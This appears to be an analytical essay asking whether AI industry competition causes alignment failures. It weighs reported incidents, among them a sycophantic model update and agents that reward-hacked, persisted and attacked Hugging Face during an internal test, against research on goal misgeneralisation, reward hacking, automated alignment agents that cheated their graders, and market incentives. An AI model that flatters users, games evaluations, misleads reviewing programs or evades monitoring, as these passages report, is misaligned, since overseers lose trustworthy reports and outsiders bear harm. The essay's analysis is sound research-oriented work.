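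Outsiders still lack much of the evidence about Anthropic's decisions. In September, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote to the company that the earliest incident it had disclosed by then, from April, went undetected for about three months. He noted that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, and complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone had warned it of such a risk. Anthropic has since given METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and permission to talk to employees about confidential matters. This could allow METR to investigate decisions that were outside its remit at OpenAI.

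That sequence also suggests that rivals can make each other more careful. Anthropic looked for its own incidents because a competitor had disclosed one.

### Who brought competition into the story?

Neither company names rivalry as a cause of any of these incidents, and METR did not investigate whether it was one. Journalists, campaigners and former employees have made the connection, and some of their evidence predates the incidents.

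In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. The employees who described the pressure were anonymous. A named spokesperson replied that the company had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had days to assess new models, down from months. It cited eight unnamed people familiar with the testing and linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

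These reports are the most direct evidence for the release claim, because they describe a developer spending less time on checks and give competition as the reason. Independent groups of anonymous sources described similar pressure about a year apart, which makes it less likely that both reports reflect one person's grievance. But the tests they described were for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and neither newspaper identified a dangerous flaw that the shorter tests had missed. The reports also do not explain the sycophantic update, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that it could have shortened.

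*How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a September 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article republished by the Hindustan Times, describes an intense rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic as both prepared to sell shares to the public, possibly by the end of the year. It reports that OpenAI set its latest internal model to work on a famous mathematics problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic's had solved one. The article does not name its sources for this episode. If the account is accurate, it shows that competition can influence a company's research priorities, but the episode did not involve skipping a safety check.

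Most of the people the *Journal* does name are critics. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, said company leaders were trapped in a "race to the bottom". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accused the companies of recklessness in pursuit of market share. Neither worked at OpenAI or Anthropic when the incidents occurred, so their comments interpret the public record and add no evidence about how the companies made decisions.

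Other people in the article suspect that financial motives push the companies in the opposite direction. Some sceptics say OpenAI and Anthropic have financial reasons to delay their share sales and that safety gives them a convenient excuse. President Trump also hinted that there was more to the executives' calls for caution than they admitted. Someone who distrusts the companies can therefore interpret both haste and delay as greed, so neither is strong evidence of motive by itself.

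The best-placed named critic is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and previously worked at OpenAI. He told NPR that AI systems are improving very quickly, that researchers don't yet know how to control them safely, and that they may not find out in time "if we keep racing". He was describing the danger in general and did not attribute a particular incident to rivalry. In his account, the race reduces the time available to solve a technical problem that already exists. Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond to NPR's requests for comment.

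Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that companies had run models internally with their cybersecurity safeguards off and without enough adversarial testing. He called this "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not name one (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Both companies have acknowledged that safeguards were off during the tests in question. Chan's criticism is about inadequate protection, whatever the motive for it.

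### What if the harm happens during testing?

Only the GPT-4o update was a public release. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's incidents occurred while the companies or their partners were testing models, including some that were never meant for customers. These incidents still fit the release claim, because it covers systems that developers run internally as well as products launched too early.

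The incidents don't fit neatly with the claim that competitive pressure is a root cause of alignment failures, though, because the tests that caused the harm were themselves safety checks. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to decide what safeguards its models needed, and Anthropic's partner built exercises that Anthropic regularly uses before a release. If competition had led these companies to cancel their security tests, these incidents would not have happened. But the companies would have known less about what their models could do, and customers might have discovered the problems instead.

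Competition could still make testing more dangerous by encouraging companies to run many tests at once without enough supervision, or to set launch dates that require results by a particular week. Both hypotheses are reasonable, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the launch schedules or staffing decisions needed to test them.

There is stronger evidence that companies protected their products better than their internal work. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Anthropic found that the safeguards in one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. Part of the difference was deliberate, since a test of maximum ability has to remove some restrictions. But OpenAI could have monitored the agents'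 reasoning without restricting what they could do, and it has since required this monitoring in tests of its most capable models.

A company's customers notice failures in its products but seldom see its internal tests. Commercial incentives may therefore shift safety spending from internal testing to products. When the tests go wrong, some of the harm falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face.

To connect any of these decisions to competition, investigators would need to know whether someone asked for a delay or more monitoring, who refused, and whether that person mentioned a rival. The companies could answer much of this from their messages and meeting records.

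| Case | Technical flaw | Decision that allowed harm | Company's explanation | Another explanation | Does the company name haste or rivalry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 (public product) | Sycophancy after several training changes | Launched despite some testers' doubts | Trial users liked it, and no launch test measured sycophancy | Too much trust in numbers | Neither |
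| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 (internal test) | Reward hacking, persistence and unauthorised cooperation between agents | Kept or restarted tests after warnings, without monitoring agents' reasoning | Poor escalation, and safeguards that did not cover internal tests | Staff treated a new problem as an ordinary security fault | Neither |
| Claude incidents, January to July 2026 (partner's tests) | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Relied on one layer of defence and trained in some faulty environments | Partner's configuration mistake, and environments produced faster than staff could vet them | Tests could not yet reveal the flaw | Haste, as a suspected contributor to the flaw |

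## Would the same failures appear if nobody were racing?

OpenAI and Anthropic trained the models in the incidents of 2025 and 2026 while competing with each other, so those incidents can't show whether the flaws would have arisen without a race. People who think the engineering problem comes first therefore point to similar failures in noncommercial research. Some of the clearest examples come from simple video games.

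### Wrong goals in simple games

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for measuring how well trained agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level, must avoid obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so researchers can produce as many as they need.

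Langosco, Koch and colleagues used this game for the coin experiment described earlier (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Even when the agents ignored the moved coin, they dodged obstacles skilfully on their way to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but during training "go right" had earned exactly the same reward as "get the coin" and was apparently easier to learn. Most of the researchers worked at universities, and they had no product to launch.

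Other games produced the same kind of failure. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another had learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually chose the gem. A third earned rewards for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys earned no reward.

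*CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, suggests that one agent had learned little about the coin. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent got the coin in 59% of levels where the coin's position was random. A simple baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. Careful developers can miss this fix, although a defender of the economic view could say they would have varied the coin's position from the start. CoinRun's designers built it to test generalisation and varied the layout and difficulty of the levels, but they still left the coin in the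 same place, because it is hard to know in advance which regularity an agent will rely on.

These experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong goal without any market pressure, but not how often this happens, because Langosco and colleagues designed the tests to reveal failures.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under some conditions, pursuing a flawed goal must eventually do harm. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world but gives a robot a score that counts only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. The person benefits from more of any attribute, but resources are limited. The robot maximizes its score, and nobody changes how it is calculated.

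The theorem covers every incomplete score that rises with each attribute it counts. Pursuing any such score will eventually bring the person's utility down to any level *u*, however low, if two conditions hold:

- For every utility level, the set of possible states at or above that level is compact, which means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
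- At least one attribute that the score leaves out can fall far enough. How far depends on *u*.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is hard to measure, so the designers score the system on revenue and engagement alone. The table works through this example, assuming that diversity and well-being start high.

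| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but the true value peaks at 20 and ends lower than it began. The loss is limited here because the score is highest when diversity and well-being reach zero, so the system gains nothing by pushing them lower. The theorem's unlimited losses require a neglected attribute that the system can keep reducing in exchange for a slightly higher score.

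The model includes no rivals, so a monopolist, a government or a charity that used an incomplete score would face the same problem. In this example, every pair of attributes eventually leaves people worse off, so choosing better attributes doesn't solve the problem. Pinter cites the theorem as one reason the AI agents in his model might pursue the wrong thing.

However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found a remedy that depends on pace. Suppose the system doesn't waste resources, and people revise the score every δ units of time, each time counting the attributes that matter most at that point. If the system changes the world at a rate of at most ε, the world changes by at most εδ between revisions. Each step makes people better off as long as a change of that size keeps the world within the region where the current score is a good guide.

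Competition could plausibly encourage companies to deploy faster systems and review them less often. A system that works twice as fast and is reviewed half as often can change four times as much before anyone corrects it. The gap between the score and what people want can exist without any race, but a race could make a manageable gap harmful.

### The same pressure with different training

Experiments can also keep competition constant and change only the training. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward hack in production training also became misaligned in other ways, and that some changes to the training reduced this effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is an independent replication in a simple environment that other researchers can use. When the model learned to exploit loopholes there, it also did worse on separate tests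 of misalignment.

Two remedies worked in the replication. One was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the loophole is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to associate the behaviour with breaking rules. The other was to make the environments robust by removing the loopholes.

A third remedy, training the model on invented documents meant to override the association between reward hacking and other misconduct, failed. Tests suggested that the model had absorbed the new belief, but learning to hack still made it more misaligned. The documents also raised misalignment from the start, mainly on a test of whether the model would disrupt a monitor. The same technique worked when it taught the model a new association instead of overriding an old one.

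Nobody in any of these conditions was trying to beat a rival, so the differences came from the training, which supports a technical explanation. Competition is still relevant, though, because the two successful remedies take different amounts of work. Building robust environments takes staff time, and Anthropic has admitted that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Inoculation prompting only requires adding an instruction to a prompt, so once someone had discovered that it worked, a hurried developer could use it as easily as a patient one.

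### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the bleakest version of the technical reply in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). Developers can learn from the mistakes of weak systems because people survive them. But he argues that once a system can kill everyone, a serious mistake leaves nobody to learn from it, so developers must succeed on the first critical attempt.

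He gives several reasons to expect that attempt to fail. Developers have to train a system in conditions where its errors are survivable, so its good behaviour must carry over to new, dangerous conditions. The coin-seeking agent failed a much easier version of this test. Some problems, such as a system behaving well to deceive its overseers, may not appear until the system is already dangerous. Even training on an exact measure doesn't ensure that a system will pursue that measure. Human raters also make predictable errors, which a system trained on their ratings will learn.

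None of these reasons involves a rival, so a cautious project working alone with present knowledge should expect to fail as well. In the earlier race example, *k* measured how safe full effort can make a system, and Yudkowsky thinks *k* is close to zero for the first critical attempt. Others look for a single technical cause of the various failures. Their main candidates are reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes regardless of how the system reaches them, and the limits of human evaluation.

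Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the book's website, advises world leaders to first decide whether to rush ahead, and then discuss whom a superintelligence should serve. If the argument is right, replacing a reckless company with a public-spirited government would not prevent the loss of control.

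But Yudkowsky also concedes points that the economic side can use. He thinks human scientists could solve alignment with 100 years and unlimited retries, and that with a textbook from a century in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also attributes the shortage of time partly to the number of developers, estimating that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it. A critic of competition can therefore reply that rivalry keeps researchers from getting the century they need.

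The concession has two parts, however, and ending the race would deliver only one of them. The table shows how Yudkowsky rates each combination.

| | One critical attempt | Unlimited safe retries |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited time** | The present situation, which he expects to be fatal | A grave threat to humanity by historical standards |
| **Unlimited time** | A grave threat to humanity by historical standards | Solvable |

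Without rivals, developers would have more time, but they still couldn't safely repeat the first critical attempt. Yudkowsky says that most of the danger comes from having only one attempt, so in his view competition makes a very hard problem worse but isn't its root cause.

This reasoning depends on a sharp line between systems whose mistakes people survive and systems whose mistakes they don't. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to a critical review of the book, quotes the reviewer's objection that slow and continuous progress would give people "more than one shot at the goal". If so, each generation would provide some of the retries Yudkowsky thinks are missing, and extra time would be worth much more. The reply answers that new problems will appear as systems become more capable, and that rapid gains could bring many of them at once. Nobody can settle this in advance, since it concerns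 systems that don't yet exist.

MIRI's technical governance team nevertheless wants to stop the race. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous AI development until it can proceed without catastrophic risks. Many economic critics would welcome such a halt too. The two groups can support the same treaty while disagreeing about the cause of the problem, so calls for a pause aren't evidence that competition is its root cause.

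### Ten failures that effort reduced

Yudkowsky also doubts that more money would help, because he thinks alignment researchers mostly choose problems where they can appear to succeed. He wrote that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. But there is now evidence that more effort helps with failures researchers can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to search for training methods that would reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and reward hacking. Kirchner works at Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

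For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent would read the literature, write up a method and train the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then tested the result on three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, it calculated

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

which is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method had closed. A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

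For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the original size, and almost always to an automated audit designed to provoke misconduct over several turns of conversation. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The researchers could not revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it.

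Another test is closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

These results are evidence against the idea that no amount of effort helps with known flaws. A critic could conclude that companies that release models with these flaws haven't tried hard enough. But the results also weaken the economic explanation, because the work was cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would come to at most $960, plus the cost of computing power for training and testing. A safety tax that small would hardly deter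 even a company facing fierce competition.

The improvements were partial. In a separate comparison on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap across runs. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that benchmarks and audits only approximate behaviour in real use.

The agents also cheated, and Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods for it. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format, or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. No company stood to gain customers from this cheating, which was the same kind of reward hacking the project was trying to reduce. However, the agents' underlying model came from a company with competitors.

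### Does a slower pace turn into knowledge?

The economic argument depends on extra time producing methods that work, as it did for the coin-seeking agent. Within about two years of the first experiments, researchers had shown that varied training prevents the failure, and *CoinRun* had described another method, ACE, that learned the right goal without any rewards in the new levels. But ACE had to keep learning in those levels, which would be an unsafe way to correct a system whose first mistake could be fatal.

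Chen and colleagues could make fast progress because they could use benchmarks to check whether a method had worked. Other parts of alignment research have no such test, so more time there might produce false confidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers what could happen if developers hand alignment research to AI agents. The researchers might find no solution and know it. The more worrying possibility is that the work looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, so the developers go ahead, believing the next system is safe. A longer schedule wouldn't necessarily expose such errors.

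The failed remedy in *Shallow Beliefs* is a small example of how this could happen. Its first tests were reassuring, and a team in a hurry might have stopped there. Having more time helped only because the researchers knew which further experiment to run.

A slower pace would probably help most with failures that researchers can detect only by running long experiments. Chen and colleagues warn that some harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that observing them reliably could take many long runs. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A company that expects a rival to launch next month has a reason to cut these experiments short.

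This also affects how much to trust Gan's estimate of what a slowdown would achieve, because the estimate assumes steady progress in safety research. That assumption is plausible for failures that have good tests or that long experiments would reveal, but much harder to defend for failures that nobody yet knows how to detect.

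## Does the market punish misaligned systems?

The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' study reduced several known flaws at little cost, so a developer with a reason to fix such flaws could probably do so. Customers may provide that reason, since few people want to pay for a system that pursues something other than what they asked for. If customers leave misaligned products for better ones, competition pushes developers toward alignment, the opposite of what the generation claim predicts.

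### Alignment as a selling point

The early history of chatbots supports this view. A language model trained only to predict the next word may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, which makes it an awkward product. Developers want a product that is easy to use and answers accurately and helpfully, and Bengio and colleagues note that this goal only partly overlaps with predicting words. Reinforcement learning from human feedback narrowed the gap, and by 2023 most chatbot makers used it, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Fortune, 2023). Developers probably adopted this alignment technique mainly because it made their products more useful.

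Customers also object to some flaws. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days of users' complaints, and participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made a commercial case for safety, saying "No one says 'we want a less safe product'" (quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*). A Fortune profile of the company had a section headed "Safety leads to sales".

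Her remark is true, but customers do ask for cheaper and faster systems that interrupt them less often, and each of these qualities can make a system less safe. Strong sales to businesses also don't show that buyers chose Anthropic's models for their safety, since they may have chosen them because they liked how the models write code.

### Can a careful company start a "race to the top"?

Anthropic has long argued that a safety-minded company can improve its rivals' behaviour by competing with them. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported Dario Amodei's argument that the way his company competes could set off a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them.

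The company's main attempt was its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds that triggered stricter safeguards. For example, if a model became able to help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to strengthen its protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, and that some companies later added filters for weapons-related content similar to Anthropic's. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents.

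Rivals might have written such policies anyway, to satisfy governments or their own staff, and publishing a policy is easy. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on whether leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

The race to the top worked less well when safeguards became expensive. Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025 and says the cost was reasonable. But it says some protections planned for more capable models might be impossible without help from other companies and governments. In February 2026 it rewrote its safeguards policy and dropped its promise to pause if it could not provide adequate safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, the company argued that less responsible developers might take the lead if it slowed down alone. Some of the stronger measures, such as security that could stop states from stealing its models,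 became recommendations for the whole industry.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige the company to pay for costly safeguards or even pause. The thresholds were hard to apply as well. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high.

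The new policy keeps one element of the race to the top. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better, it promises to make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund welcome this promise but worry that companies that copied the original policy will now copy the retreat. The cost condition also limits the promise, because a race to the top is most likely to be needed for safeguards that cost a company much more than its rivals are paying.

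### When does safety pay?

Askell and colleagues use the economics of product safety to explain when a company can expect to profit from making its products safe. If companies know how safe their products are, and buyers can find out and prefer the safer ones, then unsafe products sell for less or not at all and damage the maker's reputation. They may also lead to lawsuits and burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has good reason to invest in safety.

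*Emergent Alignment via Competition* formalizes this argument. In one of its models, a user tries every provider's AI and then signs up with the provider that serves her best, and the result described earlier still holds under the same market condition. But the proof assumes that she can work out how much she would gain from each AI before she chooses.

Real buyers often can't tell how safe an AI model is. Askell and colleagues compare complex AI models with aviation software, whose safety consumers can't judge directly. Buyers could wait to see which products fail, but they and the public would be exposed to the failures in the meantime, and some failures may be irreversible. Benchmarks don't always help either. Bengio and colleagues report that models tuned to sound warm made more errors but scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

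Sometimes the company doesn't know either, and the prospect of losing customers won't make an overconfident developer fix a problem it hasn't noticed.

In established industries such as pharmaceuticals, Askell and colleagues think that liability and regulation do much to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. They expect both to be weaker for AI:

- **Liability.** A company can't pay more in damages than it has, so it may give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than that. Bengio and colleagues add that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, because the model's developer, the maker of the application, the business that deployed it and the user may all share responsibility.
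- **Regulation.** Regulators need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.
- **Sudden progress.** If one developer leapt years ahead of everyone else, it might gain so much that customers' disapproval would hardly matter.

Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They don't believe this is true, but they regard it as a worst case because the other motives of owners and employees usually favour caution.

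### Harm to people who aren't customers

Even a perfectly informed buyer has little reason to pay to protect strangers. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. If the software is biased, defendants suffer, but they didn't choose or buy it. Future generations are in an even weaker position, since they can't stop buying a product today or sue its maker.

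Bengio and colleagues call such externalities a market failure. They expect companies to have the weakest incentives to prevent harm when it is spread across many people, appears late or is hard to trace. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make a sexual image of another person without consent, the user gets what they asked for, but the victim is harmed.

Companies sometimes ask governments to correct such failures. Microsoft called for facial recognition rules that would make companies invest in preventing misuse. Askell and colleagues explain that without such rules or liability for the harm, safeguards might cost a company more than it gained from them.

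### How prices can restrain a misaligned agent

Pinter's model includes both a cost to the buyer and a risk shared by everyone. His running example is a software company whose AI agent can use its computing capacity to write good software or to pass evaluations without delivering the software. The owner knows the agent's goals but can't control how it uses the capacity.

The agent decides how much capacity *b* to divert by weighing two quantities:

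1. **What diversion adds.** In the main version of the model, the agent's proxy score is *c* · log(1 + *b*/*b*<sub>0</sub>). The weight *c* measures how much the agent cares about the score, and *b*<sub>0</sub> controls how quickly the reward from further diversion shrinks. Diverting one more small unit adds *c*/(*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*) per unit.
2. **What diversion costs.** That unit could have earned the firm a profit, which the agent also values. It counts only the share *m* of profit that it expects to survive a common loss, such as a failure that spreads through many firms' systems.

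The agent diverts capacity until the two are equal:

*m* × marginal profit of useful work = *c*/(*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*).

The table shows the result when *c* and *b*<sub>0</sub> are both 1.

| Marginal profit of useful work | Share expected to survive (*m*) | Capacity diverted (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The first two rows illustrate what Pinter calls price discipline. As described earlier, widespread diversion lowers wages and makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. If the marginal profit of that work rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the agent diverts a quarter as much. At a marginal profit of 1 or more, with no common risk, it would divert nothing, even though its goal would be just as flawed.

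The third row adds common risk. A 50% chance of losing half of all income would reduce *m* to 0.75. This lowers the reward for useful work but not the proxy score, so the agent diverts more. In the full model, this extra diversion makes the common loss even more likely.

This feedback can produce two stable outcomes from the same starting conditions. In one of Pinter's examples, where a common loss destroys 99% of output, agents may divert about 3% of capacity or about 87%. A third equilibrium, at about 35%, is unstable because small errors in the agents' expectations would move the economy away from it. The other figures in this table follow from his formulas.

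| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of the common loss | 14% | 99% |
| Share of profit expected to survive | 86% | 2% |
| Marginal profit of useful work | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| Marginal profit × share expected to survive | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Price discipline still operates in the bad outcome, where useful work earns about five times as much at the margin. But agents expect almost none of the profit to remain, so they keep pursuing the score. Each outcome sustains itself because agents have more reason to divert when they expect others to divert a lot.

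Owners can also buy too much AI capacity, partly because they take the common risk as given. In another example, firms install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for people overall. That result can reverse with two industries, because expanding one may raise prices in the other and draw the second industry's agents back to useful work. In the one-industry model, people would also gain if all firms moved a little spending from capacity to verification, such as hidden tests that are harder to cheat.

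### What the model leaves out

Pinter models firms that use AI agents, not the laboratories that build them, so his results don't directly show whether a race makes developers careless. The firms in his model also can't replace a dishonest agent with a better one from another provider. Pinter suggests that switching could add a second kind of discipline, and that weaknesses shared by several providers might increase the common risk, but he leaves both possibilities to later research.

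Pinter's estimates of the size of these effects came from four language models, which each assessed an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms three times. Their central answers implied that agents would divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, with a yearly chance of a common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%. None implied a second, worse equilibrium. But the language models had also estimated how much agents would divert without any common risk, and Pinter acknowledges that these estimates largely determined the low result. The language models supplied 36 further scenarios, two of which implied a chance of loss of about 68% and 83%. All these figures are based on AI systems' guesses about AI misconduct, and nobody has yet estimated Pinter's model from data on real firms.

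### Which failures will customers catch?

Whether the market will correct a failure depends largely on whether the buyer can see the failure and whether the buyer is harmed by it.

| | The buyer bears the harm | Other people bear the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The buyer can see it** | A coding agent delivers software that crashes. The buyer complains or switches provider. | An agent sends spam that brings in sales. The buyer may be pleased. |
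| **The buyer can't easily see it** | A coding agent passes the tests by cheating, or a chatbot gives pleasant but bad advice. Correction comes late, if at all. | A model behaves well in tests and harms outsiders when nobody is watching. Customers have neither the evidence nor much reason to act. |

Markets are best at correcting failures that customers notice and suffer from themselves, partly because of competition. A customer tired of broken software can punish its maker only by switching to a competitor. Removing competitive pressure could therefore make AI systems worse in this respect, which counts against the claim that competition is a root cause of alignment failures.

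In the other three boxes, customers give a developer little reward for spending on prevention, while a rival that skips the work can charge less or launch sooner. Sycophancy is a difficult case because buyers notice and dislike gross flattery but may enjoy a milder bias toward their own opinions. The generation claim is most plausible for this milder bias and for cheating that customers can't detect.

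Outside measures can change which failures the market punishes. An independent test that buyers trust makes hidden flaws visible, though only those that someone knows how to look for. A law that makes companies pay for harm to outsiders gives them a financial reason to prevent it. Neither measure requires companies to stop competing.

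## Have other competitive industries become safe?

Drug companies compete fiercely, and the first to sell a new kind of medicine can earn a great deal, yet they don't routinely skip safety tests to get there first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised this objection to models of AI races in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He suggested that market forces, regulation and legal liability had kept minimum safety standards high enough to prevent a race to the bottom. He argued that it is therefore an empirical question which safety problems competition causes in AI, and that abstract models can't answer it.

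Askell and colleagues had already given the same explanation, but they allowed for another. In some technological races, trying to build a large lead may be a poor strategy, so companies gain little by cutting corners. If that is why drug companies act safely, AI developers might too.

The drug industry shows that rivals can compete hard when all of them must meet a minimum standard, but not how they would behave without one. Grey and Segerie point out that a company must test a drug extensively before selling it, and that cutting corners risks rejection by the regulator and lawsuits.

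Carmakers once had to meet a lower minimum safety standard. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recounts that Ford faced growing competition from imports in the 1960s, when its president liked to say that "Safety doesn't sell". One expert whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed recalled similar behaviour among car and chemical companies, and expected the pressure to be stronger in AI because the winner might take everything.

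### Do competing inspectors become lenient?

Vehicle inspection is a cleaner test of competition than drugs or cars, because stations sell much the same service, the government controls the price, and the number of rivals varies from place to place. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year. Most stations also repaired cars, so a station could lose years of repair work by failing a polluting car.

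Mechanics could also cheat by erasing the fault codes stored in the car's computer before the test. Erasing them also resets several "readiness" indicators, which recover only after the car has been driven for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could take the test with two indicators unset, but newer cars could have only one, so cheating was easier with the older cars.

Bennett and colleagues counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and estimated how much one more rival raised the share of cars that passed. They controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for area and year.

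| Stations or cars | Change in pass rate for each extra rival, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All stations | +0.09 |
| Stations that test only their owner's fleet | No increase |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 (easier to cheat) | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 onward (harder to cheat) | About 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch stations | About 0 |

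The overall effect is small. On average 93% of cars passed, so with an extra rival nearby, stations passed about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. But the pattern is hard to explain without both competition and cheating, since leniency rose only where customers could leave and mechanics could manipulate the test. Leniency rose even though the state audited every station at least once in 2010 and revoked 66 licences that year.

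A second study found a much larger effect. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) used 15 million inspections of older vehicles in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may operate in each local market. When the government let in a new company, the pass rate at existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part of the inspection rose by about 5 points from 90%, so stations rejected half as many polluting cars as before.

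The effect was strongest where a monopoly gained its first rival. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where the market was already crowded. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which also has many competitors, they found almost no effect there either, although other data pointed to widespread cheating.

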